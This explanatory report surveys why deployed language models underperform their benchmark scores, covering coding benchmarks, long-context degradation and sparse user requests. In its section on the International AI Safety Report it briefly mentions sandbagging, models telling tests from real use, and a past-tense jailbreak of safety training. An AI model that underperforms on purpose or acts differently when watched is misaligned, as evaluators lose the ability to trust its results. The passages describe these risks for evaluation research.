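# When deployed AI models perform worse than their evaluations predicted

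## What an evaluation predicts and how the prediction can fail

An evaluation of an AI model is a test used to predict how the model will perform or behave in use. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method that let developers and buyers compare models. Deployment comes afterwards, when people or organisations use a model for their own tasks. Performance in deployment often differs from what the evaluation predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, states that results before deployment often seem to overstate a system's practical utility, and calls this mismatch an "evaluation gap".

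### A score read as a forecast

Suppose a coding model resolves 60% of the issues (bug reports and feature requests) on a benchmark. A firm buys access to the model and expects it to resolve 60% of the issues in the firm's own code. For that expectation to be right, the firm's issues must resemble the benchmark's and take about as many steps to resolve. The firm must also use the same model that was tested, run it with the same surrounding software, and judge success by the same standard.

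*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in enough detail to check these assumptions. The company Scale AI built it from 1,865 problems in 41 code repositories, aiming to come closer to professional work than earlier benchmarks had, but its inputs are still tidier than most firms' own. Human writers rewrote the issues, filled in missing information, listed requirements that match the tests and, where necessary, named the functions the tests look for. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their runs measure whether a model can carry out a well-described change but not whether it can resolve ambiguity, which is also necessary when a firm's tickets are only two lines long.

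The length of the code change a task requires varies a lot even between benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier benchmark, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. The reference solutions in SWE-Bench Pro average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools. Its harness, or scaffold, is the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Deng and colleagues ran every model in a harness called SWE-Agent because they had found that an alternative, Agentless, worked poorly for editing several files and produced low scores, but a firm's engineers will use whatever harness comes with their coding product. On *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from companies that deploy agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in one harness and 53.45 in another.

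A patch succeeds on SWE-Bench Pro if it passes tests that show it resolves the issue and breaks nothing that worked before, but human reviewers may want more. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent's code worked but still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

An evaluation's prediction can fail if the firm does not get the model that was tested. For example, Willison (2025) quotes an admission by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September 2025.

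*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) accepts using benchmark results to predict performance in deployment for single questions with a reference answer, but not for agents that plan over long periods and use tools. That is a fair rule of thumb, though it does not give the size of the error in any given case. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a case similar to the 60% example. Leading agents had reported more than 60% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best result on a new benchmark of more recent issues was 19.25%. A comparison run on the older benchmark scored 43.20%, so the new issues do not account for the whole 40-point drop, and a good part of it probably came from differences between the agents and their settings.

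### Splitting a shortfall into parts

The shortfall is predicted performance minus actual performance. If the firm expected 60% and got 34%, its shortfall is 26 percentage points. That number is of limited use until the firm knows what caused the shortfall, because each cause has its own remedy.

Machine learning has a precedent for this kind of accounting. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examined why image classifiers lost accuracy on a newly collected test set, and split the change as follows:

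$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

*L* is the classifier's error, *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the wider populations of images they were drawn from. The first bracket is the "adaptivity gap", which can arise when developers choose their methods by looking at the old test set and so get scores that overstate accuracy. The second is the "distribution gap", which reflects a difference between the two populations. The third is random sampling variation, which with 10,000 images changes the measured accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

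The same device works for a deployed model with slightly different terms. Let *P* be the published score, *F* the score on fresh tasks of the same kind under the same conditions, *C* the score under the firm's own conditions with the service working properly, and *R* the result the firm actually gets. Then:

$$P - R = (P - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$$

The figures below are invented.

| Measurement | Issues resolved | Points lost | Cause of the loss |
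|---|---|---|---|
| *P*: published benchmark score | 60% | – | – |
| *F*: fresh tasks, same harness and limits | 53% | 7 | Inflated test score |
| *C*: the firm's issues, harness and reviewers | 38% | 15 | Change of conditions |
| *R*: the firm's results during a service fault | 34% | 4 | Fault in the deployed service |

Leaked test answers would increase the 7-point difference, and using a fresh test would fix that. The firm can reduce the 15-point difference itself by writing more detailed tickets or changing its harness, but only the provider can fix the 4-point difference.

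The brackets always add up because *F* and *C* cancel, but *F* and *C* are hard to measure. Most buyers know only *P* and *R*, and both are noisy. A score of 60% on 500 tasks has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±4 points, and a result of 34% on 100 issues has one of roughly ±9. A bracket can be negative, for example when a firm's issues are easier than the benchmark's.

Published comparisons seldom change only one condition at a time. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng and colleagues also tested models on private code bought from start-ups. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public problems and 9.1% of the private ones, and GPT-5 at its high setting resolved 41.8% and 15.7%. The paper gives a limit of 50 turns, but Scale AI's project page for the benchmark gives 250 turns and no cap on cost for the public runs. The page also lists GPT-5 (high) at 36.3% rather than 41.8%. If the private runs had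 the tighter limit, some of the drop comes from that limit rather than from the move to private code.

Changed conditions can also be hard to distinguish from a faulty service. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Anthropic's coding product in March and April 2026 to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Customers who used the models directly through the API noticed nothing, because the fault was in the harness. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. A workable rule is to call it a service fault whenever the provider's product differs from the configuration the prediction was based on, whether by accident or by choice.

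Other writers divide the problem in compatible ways. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluations should have "internal validity", meaning accurate results within the test setting, and "external validity", meaning results that can stand in for behaviour outside it. An inflated score lacks internal validity, and a change of conditions undermines external validity. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI site, similarly identifies overinflated results and unrealistic test settings. Neither scheme clearly covers a service that breaks after the test.

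Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, come closest to measuring a shortfall directly. They used scores on ordinary capability benchmarks to predict how well fifteen model services would carry out operations as agents, then subtracted the predicted performance from the observed performance. Models with similar benchmark profiles differed substantially in how well they performed as agents, and the differences persisted across subsets of tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the observed performance also came from benchmarks, so the study tested how well some benchmarks predict others and didn't measure performance in deployment.

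### Capability, propensity and the direction of an error

A model can perform worse than predicted even when it has the necessary skill. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". Propensity concerns how often a model behaves in a given way. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the difference as one between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

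Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the contrast a mathematical form. For a capability, the chance of success rises with the model's ability *θ* and falls with the difficulty *b* of the task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how steeply it climbs. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, *θ* measures the strength of the tendency, and success requires it to lie in a band between a lower limit and an upper one:

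$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \cdot \sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

In one of their examples, a model chooses between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so a very cautious model and a reckless one both choose badly, even if they can calculate the averages. The researchers pushed models from six families towards opposite extremes on four such traits. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held back from it, and propensity and capability together predicted better than either alone. The traits included a preference for red over blue, and the tasks were deliberately easy, so the experiment doesn't closely match a buyer's concerns. But it shows that testing capability alone can miss part of what determines performance. The EU code goes further and lists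 "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity.

A shortfall occurs when a useful skill is weaker in use than in the test, or when a harmful behaviour is more frequent. For a harmful behaviour, performance means the share of occasions on which the model avoids it. If a model gave dangerous advice in 1% of test conversations and gives it in 3% of real ones, its predicted performance was 99% and its realised performance is 97%. The shortfall is only 2 percentage points, even though dangerous advice is three times as frequent as the test predicted.

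An upward surprise is a capability that proves stronger in use, or under better testing, than the model's evaluation showed. Safety researchers worry about this when the capability is dangerous. For example, a model that broke into 10% of test systems might break into 30% once a user supplies better tools. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and too little of it leaves such a skill hidden. The same model can do worse than predicted in one respect and better in another. If its safeguards fail more often than expected and the dangerous skill they are meant to block is stronger than tested, each error makes the other more harmful.

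Two other events can look like evaluation errors. The first is a new model outperforming forecasters' expectations. In that case the forecast of AI progress was wrong, but the model's test results may have been accurate. The second is a low score on a hard new benchmark. In September 2025, Scale AI reported that the top models scored around 23% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The lower score is evidence against the older benchmark only if the new tasks are closer to deployment, which has to be shown separately. On that point, Hanks reports in *SWE-bench Pro* that OpenAI audited the new benchmark's public tasks and stopped recommending it.

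Scores on both benchmarks have since risen steeply. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026, and LLM Reference lists Anthropic's figure of 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 on SWE-Bench Pro in November 2026. Hanks, writing in August 2026, attributes some of the rise on SWE-Bench Pro to causes other than better models. The part that comes from newer models does not affect whether 23% was an accurate measure of the models of 2025.

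### The evaluation gap in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for errors in both directions. Their summary defines it as the failure of tests before deployment to reliably predict "real-world utility or risk", and they apply the term to both capabilities and propensities. They expect tests to overstate utility, partly because benchmarks go out of date, cover narrow tasks or overlap with training data. They stress that tests may understate risk, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and testers may therefore miss a harmful capability.

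Bengio and colleagues list three limitations of current methods. One is that many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to measure. For example, a multiple-choice format can let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, treats this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score supports the claim people draw from it. Bengio and colleagues also include "sandbagging" under this limitation, in which a model does worse in an evaluation than elsewhere. Sandbagging makes a score understate what the model can do, whereas a shortcut makes the score overstate it.

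Their next limitation is that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. This is good evidence that a benchmark can miss a large change in behaviour, though it comes from an experiment rather than deployment. Another study found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions with models that had strong scores. That study covers real use, but the shortfall can't be calculated because there is no predicted rate to compare with the observed one.

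No set of tests can anticipate every failure. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. The review covers evidence published before December 2025, so its examples concern models that developers have since replaced.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Controlled experiments keep the model the same but lengthen its input, replace tidy requests with realistic ones, or change the harness. They can show that a change in conditions causes a drop, but the drop at a particular firm may be larger or smaller. Given assumptions about whether errors are independent and whether the model can recover from them, researchers can calculate how small error rates accumulate over the many steps of a long task. Audits of benchmarks look for leaked answers and faulty scoring, so they mainly provide evidence about inflated scores. Trials with people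 measure what users achieve with a model's help, which can differ from what the model achieves alone. Records from deployed systems give the closest view of actual performance, but they rarely include a matching prediction, and people tend to write them up when something has gone wrong. This selective reporting makes it hard to tell how often models do worse than their tests predicted compared with how often they do better.

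## Experiments on longer inputs

A language model's context is all the text it works from at one time, including the user's request, any attached documents and the conversation so far. Developers measure contexts in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and advertise a context window, the most tokens a model accepts. Several models now have an advertised window of one million tokens. A firm might test a model on two-page extracts, get good answers and then give it whole case files. If the answers get worse, the loss comes from a change of conditions, which is the middle bracket in the accounting above. Performance that declines as the input grows is usually called "context rot".

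In longer work, users also give their instructions in pieces, small errors build up over many steps, and safeguards can weaken in long chats. Experiments on context rot mostly vary the text around the relevant part of the input and don't test these other changes.

### How the evidence loses attention

Before a model writes each token, its attention mechanism scores the tokens in the context for relevance, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the evidence, meaning the text that contains the answer, as:

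$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}$$

Here *s\** is the evidence's score and the *s_j* are the scores of everything else in the context. Because each score is an exponent, a few other tokens with high scores can outweigh thousands with low scores.

Suppose the evidence scores 10 and sits among 30,000 neutral tokens that score −3 each. The evidence contributes *e*¹⁰, or about 22,026. Each neutral token contributes about 0.05, and together they contribute about 1,494, so the evidence's share of the total is 22,026 / 23,520, or about 0.94. If three rival statements that also score 10 are added, each contributes another 22,026, the total rises to about 89,600, and the evidence's share falls to about 0.25.

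In this example, one rival weighs as much as 442,000 neutral tokens. Even with no rivals present, a million neutral tokens would cut the share to about 0.31. A model could restore the share to 0.94 by scoring the evidence at 13.5 instead of 10, but it may not have learned to do so at lengths that were rare in training. Real models also have many attention mechanisms working side by side and in sequence, so although the formula shows how a loss could arise, experiments are needed to measure its size.

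### From planted sentences to context rot

The best-known test of how models handle long inputs is the "needle in a haystack", in which testers plant a sentence (the needle) in a long document of unrelated text and ask the model about it. Models came to score almost perfectly, but other studies found that they read long inputs less reliably than those scores suggested. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that models do worse when the evidence sits in the middle of the context. RULER (2024) added tasks such as following a chain of references, and found that usable context lengths fell far short of advertised ones. NoLiMa (2025) removed the shared wording between question and needle, so that a model might have to work out who has been to Helsinki from a sentence about someone living next to the Kiasma museum. Accuracy then declined faster as the input grew.

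Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, on tasks that stay simple as the input grows. Chroma makes a database that retrieves passages for models to read, so it benefits commercially if long inputs prove unreliable. However, it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

In the main experiments, the researchers planted answers to questions in collections of essays and research papers, at eight input lengths and eleven positions. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The researchers wrote eight answers that matched the question's wording to varying degrees. At short lengths, the stronger models did well even on loose matches, but as the input grew, their accuracy fell faster on loose matches than on close ones. Since the models could handle the same question and answer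 in a short input, the difficulty of the pair can't explain the decline.

The researchers then added distractors, such as a sentence about advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The difference matters a lot to a buyer, even if a benchmark scores both responses as zero.

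Two results were less expected. The position of the needle made no notable difference, unlike in the 2023 study. All 18 models also did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences than when they left the essays in their original order. Chroma doesn't explain why, but the result shows that the arrangement of the surrounding text affects accuracy even at a fixed length.

A more realistic task used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Models answered either from the full history, averaging about 113,000 tokens, or from the relevant parts alone, averaging about 300. Every model did much better on the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of two gardening events, although it did. Letting models reason before answering raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained.

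Chroma also asked models to copy sequences of 25 to 10,000 words, each made of one repeated word with a single different word among the repeats. Accuracy again fell with length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced unrelated text. But the output in this task grows with the input, so a longer sequence gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

Chroma presents its needle tests as isolating the effect of length, and they come closer to that than most earlier work. But a longer haystack of essays also contains more sentences on the needle's subject, so the amount of text that a model could confuse with the needle still grew with length.

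### Long documents and long searches

Firms more often want answers from a set of documents than a fact hidden in unrelated text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig filled document templates from a database of invented facts, so that answers could be scored automatically and would not be in the models' training data. Some questions needed facts from one document and others from several. A third set was about things the documents did not contain, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

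Of these models, 26 could take inputs of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss between those lengths was 10.4 percentage points, with losses ranging from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only Llama 3.2 1B did not degrade. Its score rose from 24.8% to 28.6%, which Roig attributes to noise in a model that performed poorly throughout.

A short test could also have led a buyer to the wrong model. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 405B beat a version of Qwen3 4B, a model about a hundredth of its size, by 84.8% to 79.4%. At 128,000 tokens, the smaller model was slightly ahead, by 59.6% to 58.3%. Even a test at 128,000 tokens would have given little warning of GLM 4.6's drop at 200,000, where it scored 37.7%, after 93.3% at 32,000 and 85.8% at 128,000.

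Models usually fabricated more as inputs got longer. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at both 32,000 tokens (1.19%) and 128,000 tokens (3.19%). At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models tested stayed below 10%, and GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to 71.6% of the questions about missing things. GLM 4.7, however, fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, before getting much worse at 200,000.

Accuracy falls partly because a longer context holds more documents to count or compare, which makes the questions harder. As the context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that require combining documents, and from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about a single document. The smaller drop better indicates how length and clutter affect an otherwise unchanged task. Roig picked the best temperature setting (how much randomness goes into a model's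 choice of words) for each model at each length, so a firm that uses one fixed setting could see lower scores.

As agents work, they fill their contexts with search results, web pages and their own reasoning. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four open models as search agents on three benchmarks, with context windows of about 200,000 or 256,000 tokens. Long before the windows were full, the agents often said they could not solve the problem, or gave a wrong answer while admitting they were unsure of it. 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these ways on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web-research questions, compared with 26.0% and 17.0% on the other two benchmarks.

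Xia and colleagues sorted runs by the length each happened to reach, so hard questions could have caused both the long runs and the failures. They partly address this by showing that the same endings were common among failed runs on questions that a model got right at least 80% of the time. Agents were therefore also stopping early on questions they could solve. Among runs of similar length, those with more fruitless steps failed this way more often. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching barely helped, lowering the rate on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%.

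When GLM-4.7 shortened its context by summarising its progress each time the text reached 32,000 tokens, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 33.8% to 49.0%. It also made more than twice as many tool calls, and 41.6% of its runs now ended without an answer because they hit a limit. Some of the gain probably came from the extra searching, so the 15 points do not measure only the harm done by a long context.

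### Length or competing text

Du and colleagues argued in 2025 that input length by itself lowers performance. According to Liu, they masked the added text, hiding it from the model's attention, but kept counting its positions. The evidence therefore stayed just as far from the question, with no visible text in between to distract the model. Scores still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens. If that result holds generally, tidying the documents won't be enough, and a full solution will require shorter inputs or better models.

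Liu's November 2026 experiment added the comparison that this design lacked, with the same kind of filler left visible. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. Liu kept the context length and the position of that statement fixed and varied the filler. The filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or made of statements in the same format, some of which gave the river a different code. In another version, Liu masked the filler.

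On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, accuracy with visible neutral text stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With the competing statements, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. Accuracy was lower when neutral text was masked than when it was visible. At 32,000 tokens, masking a filler of random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the filler visible did not lower it at all. Liu attributes this to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbers, which is unlike anything in the model's training. Masking is therefore a faulty control for length, since the gap may be what lowers accuracy.

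Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the evidence. Across 126,473 trials on five models, the logarithm of that share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of length. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the share fell to about 0.35, then deteriorated quickly. This fits the softmax account, but the result is a correlation because Liu did not change the attention directly.

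Liu does not discuss a problem with the contradicting statements. If a context gives several codes for the river and nothing marks one as correct, a model can only guess, and the contexts of about 32,000 tokens held some 50 rival codes on average. Where no rival code was present, the five models scored between 0.97 and 1.00, even with other statements in the same format around the evidence. Liu's low scores therefore show that contradictions reduce performance, but they are weak evidence that models can't pick out an identifiable fact from similar ones. However, the near-perfect scores come only from contexts of at most 2,048 tokens, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction. Chroma's distractors left a single right answer, and they still reduced performance more in longer inputs.

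Liu's evidence that length alone does little harm to performance is also limited. The main test used models of at most 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a single synthetic task. Beyond about 4,000 tokens, the result for neutral text comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B alone. Another model, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 0.91 with neutral text at only 2,048 tokens. Few firms have documents that resemble the random numbers in the study.

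Reasoning may also respond differently from retrieval. Liu repeated the masking test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and scores again fell, by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. With 4,096 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 57.5% when the filler was neutral text and 53.9% when that text was masked, compared with 59.1% without filler. Visible whitespace cut its score to 36.0%. Whitespace contains no rival statements, so competition from the filler's meaning can't fully explain the losses. Liu accepts that length may still hurt reasoning and has no MMLU results with visible filler beyond 4,096 tokens.

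For a firm that wants to look up facts, the evidence favours removing duplicates and outdated versions of documents before worrying about the total number of tokens. It doesn't yet support doing the same for analysis that draws on the whole file.

### One million tokens in 2026

The small models in Liu's experiment are a poor guide to the strongest current ones, whose developers publish results at up to a million tokens. In MRCR v2, a common retrieval benchmark, a model reads a long conversation containing several near-identical requests and must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the fifth of eight poems on the same subject. The hardest common version has eight of these "needles". The test deliberately includes similar passages that compete with the right one, but the order of the requests determines which is correct.

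In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* compared models that were all advertised as accepting a million tokens and found large differences. It also shows how a limited test range can hide a weakness. GPT-5.2 had looked nearly perfect, scoring 98.2% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but its window ended at 256,000. The decline beyond that length showed up only in its successor, GPT-5.4, which accepted a million. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reported much higher scores than those companies' models had achieved in March.

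| Model | Length tested (tokens) | Eight-needle MRCR v2 score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 million | 54.0% | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
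| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |

Google uses its own variant of the test and measures at one million tokens, while OpenAI covers a range of lengths, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little. The rise within OpenAI's range, from 36.6% to 96.3%, is far too large for these differences in testing to matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Willison says OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts.

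For this kind of lookup, GPT-6 Astra has largely solved retrieval at a million tokens. Its score also shows that a model can find the right passage among near-identical ones when the question identifies it. A buyer can't assume the same of every model that advertises a million-token context. Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose model card dates from July 2026, scored 91.8% at 128,000 tokens and 54.0% at a million. Gemini 4 came later, so that result doesn't show what Google's newest models can do. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so a customer on a cheaper setting may get worse results. It also notes that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from that of the version it tested.

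Models have more room to improve at reasoning over long inputs. GraphWalks tests this by giving a model a long list of links between nodes. In one version, the model must follow successive links outwards from a starting node (breadth-first search). In another, it must name a node's "parents", the nodes that link directly to it. The F1 score, out of 100 here, penalises both wrong and missing nodes.

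The website Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, gives results for Claude Mythos 5, a model of the same class as Claude Fable 5. On breadth-first search, which requires following several links in turn, Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On the parents task, which requires finding only direct links, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens, 18 points higher than on breadth-first search at the same length.

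The drop between 256,000 and a million tokens is harder to interpret because, as Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input means a larger graph, which makes the problem itself harder. Mythos 5 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI's long-context table for GPT-6 Astra covers only MRCR. On these results, reasoning across a million tokens is improving but not solved, and a high retrieval score is a poor predictor of it.

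Some products avoid the problem by keeping less text in the model's context. Anthropic says Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its output by using its own notes. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, used to summarise a session when the context window filled up, which could lose details such as why an earlier fix had failed. GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes there and search the earlier text. These features let a model do a long task without one enormous context, but success then depends on what the model writes down and whether it finds the right passage again, which MRCR and GraphWalks don't measure.

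## Experiments with realistic user requests

Users also word their requests differently from the problems in evaluations. A benchmark problem often reads like a full report written for strangers, while a developer who hits a bug may type one line and paste in an error message. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the inputs a model was tested on and the inputs it receives in use.

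Real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in more than the request. To isolate the request's effect, researchers change only the text the model receives and keep the task, code, tests, harness and model the same. If the score falls by more than it varies between reruns, the change in the request caused the fall.

### What developers leave out

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 developer requests with 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The requests came from a public collection of more than 5,800 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first request from each session, kept those that asked for new code or a bug fix, and discarded text that another tool had written.

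In 88% of the real requests, the developer gave a problem statement and at most some extra context, such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark problems contained so little information. Among bug fixes, the largest difference was how often the writer described the behaviour they wanted.

| Part of a bug-fix request | Share of real requests | Share of benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | 99.8% | 100.0% |
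| Desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Software environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |

Tone also differed, with 87% of real requests casual and 94% of benchmark problems formal. Real requests were shorter, averaging 1,427 characters compared with 1,672 to 2,776 on four coding benchmarks. The gap was smaller than one might expect, probably because some developers paste in long error messages.

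One task concerns Sphinx, a program that builds documentation. The benchmark form of the task contains all five parts in the table. The user form consists of "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by a warning about a duplicate entry for "mysql". It doesn't specify what Sphinx should do instead. An agent could treat "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms, merge the two entries or suppress the warning, and the benchmark's tests may not accept all three.

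### The same coding tasks with sparser requests

Kim and colleagues built 381 "task families", each containing several versions of the request for one task. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each original problem into the parts above, then reworded them in a casual, direct style while keeping code, error messages and file paths intact. For the main test, roughly three-quarters of the requests had only a problem statement, and the rest also included some context. Seven models attempted the original and realistic versions three times each in the same simple harness.

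| Model | Resolved, original request | Resolved, realistic request | Change on bug fixes (points) | Change on feature requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
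| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

All seven models scored lower on the realistic requests, by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or 13.6% of the original score. With the same proportional loss, the firm that expected to resolve 60% of its issues would resolve about 52%.

MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. The shift between the two models is statistically significant, but a buyer shouldn't give it much weight, because they finished only half a point apart and the researchers chose this pair from 21 possible pairs.

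To find out which details mattered, Kim and colleagues removed them one at a time and retested four of the models. On bug fixes, removing the additional information, the environment and the steps to reproduce lowered the success rate by 1.8 points in total. Removing the desired behaviour then lowered it by another 8.0 points on average, and by at least 7.1 for every model. Casual wording that kept all the information made no difference on average for bug fixes, and lowered scores on feature requests by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

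Explaining the motivation for a feature request raised scores by 3.4 points on average, although the effect was clear for only one model. Sparse requests probably hurt less for features because a feature request already describes what the software should do. For bug fixes, users can recover most of the lost performance by adding a sentence or two. DeepSeek V4 Pro fixed 48.1% of bugs when given only the problem statement, 56.6% when the request also gave the desired behaviour, and 59.4% with the original text.

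Some of those 8 points may come from the scoring. The researchers merged SWE-Bench Pro's list of requirements, which match its tests, into the problem before dividing it into parts. Wherever GPT-5.4 classified a requirement as desired behaviour, removing that part also removed information about how to pass the tests. An agent working from the sparse version could write a fix the user would have accepted and still fail the tests.

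The choice of tasks probably also makes the drop from realistic requests look larger than it would be across the two full benchmarks. Every family came from a problem with all the parts present, but about a quarter of the benchmarks' bug reports already omit the desired behaviour.

Other limits of the study could make the measured drop too small or too large. GPT-5.4 wrote the "user" requests and copied every technical detail accurately, whereas real users misremember file names and misdescribe symptoms. But many firms give their coding agents standing instructions about the codebase, which could supply some of the details missing from the requests. The study also left out the strongest models available when it appeared in August 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A stronger model might infer the desired behaviour from the code, though DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the seven tested,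 lost as many points as any other.

The test also didn't let agents ask questions or users correct misunderstandings. In practice, a user can often clarify a vague request in the next message. Whether this works depends on how well models use information spread across several messages.

### Instructions spread over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the numbers in later messages.

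GPT-4o-mini played the user. At each turn it revealed at most one piece, the one that best fitted the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model could recover from a wrong early answer. The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions covering code, database queries, software commands, maths, table captions and summaries. They ran each instruction ten times per model in each condition.

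Splitting the instruction lowered scores by an average of 39% of their original value. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on code and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When models received all the pieces together in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

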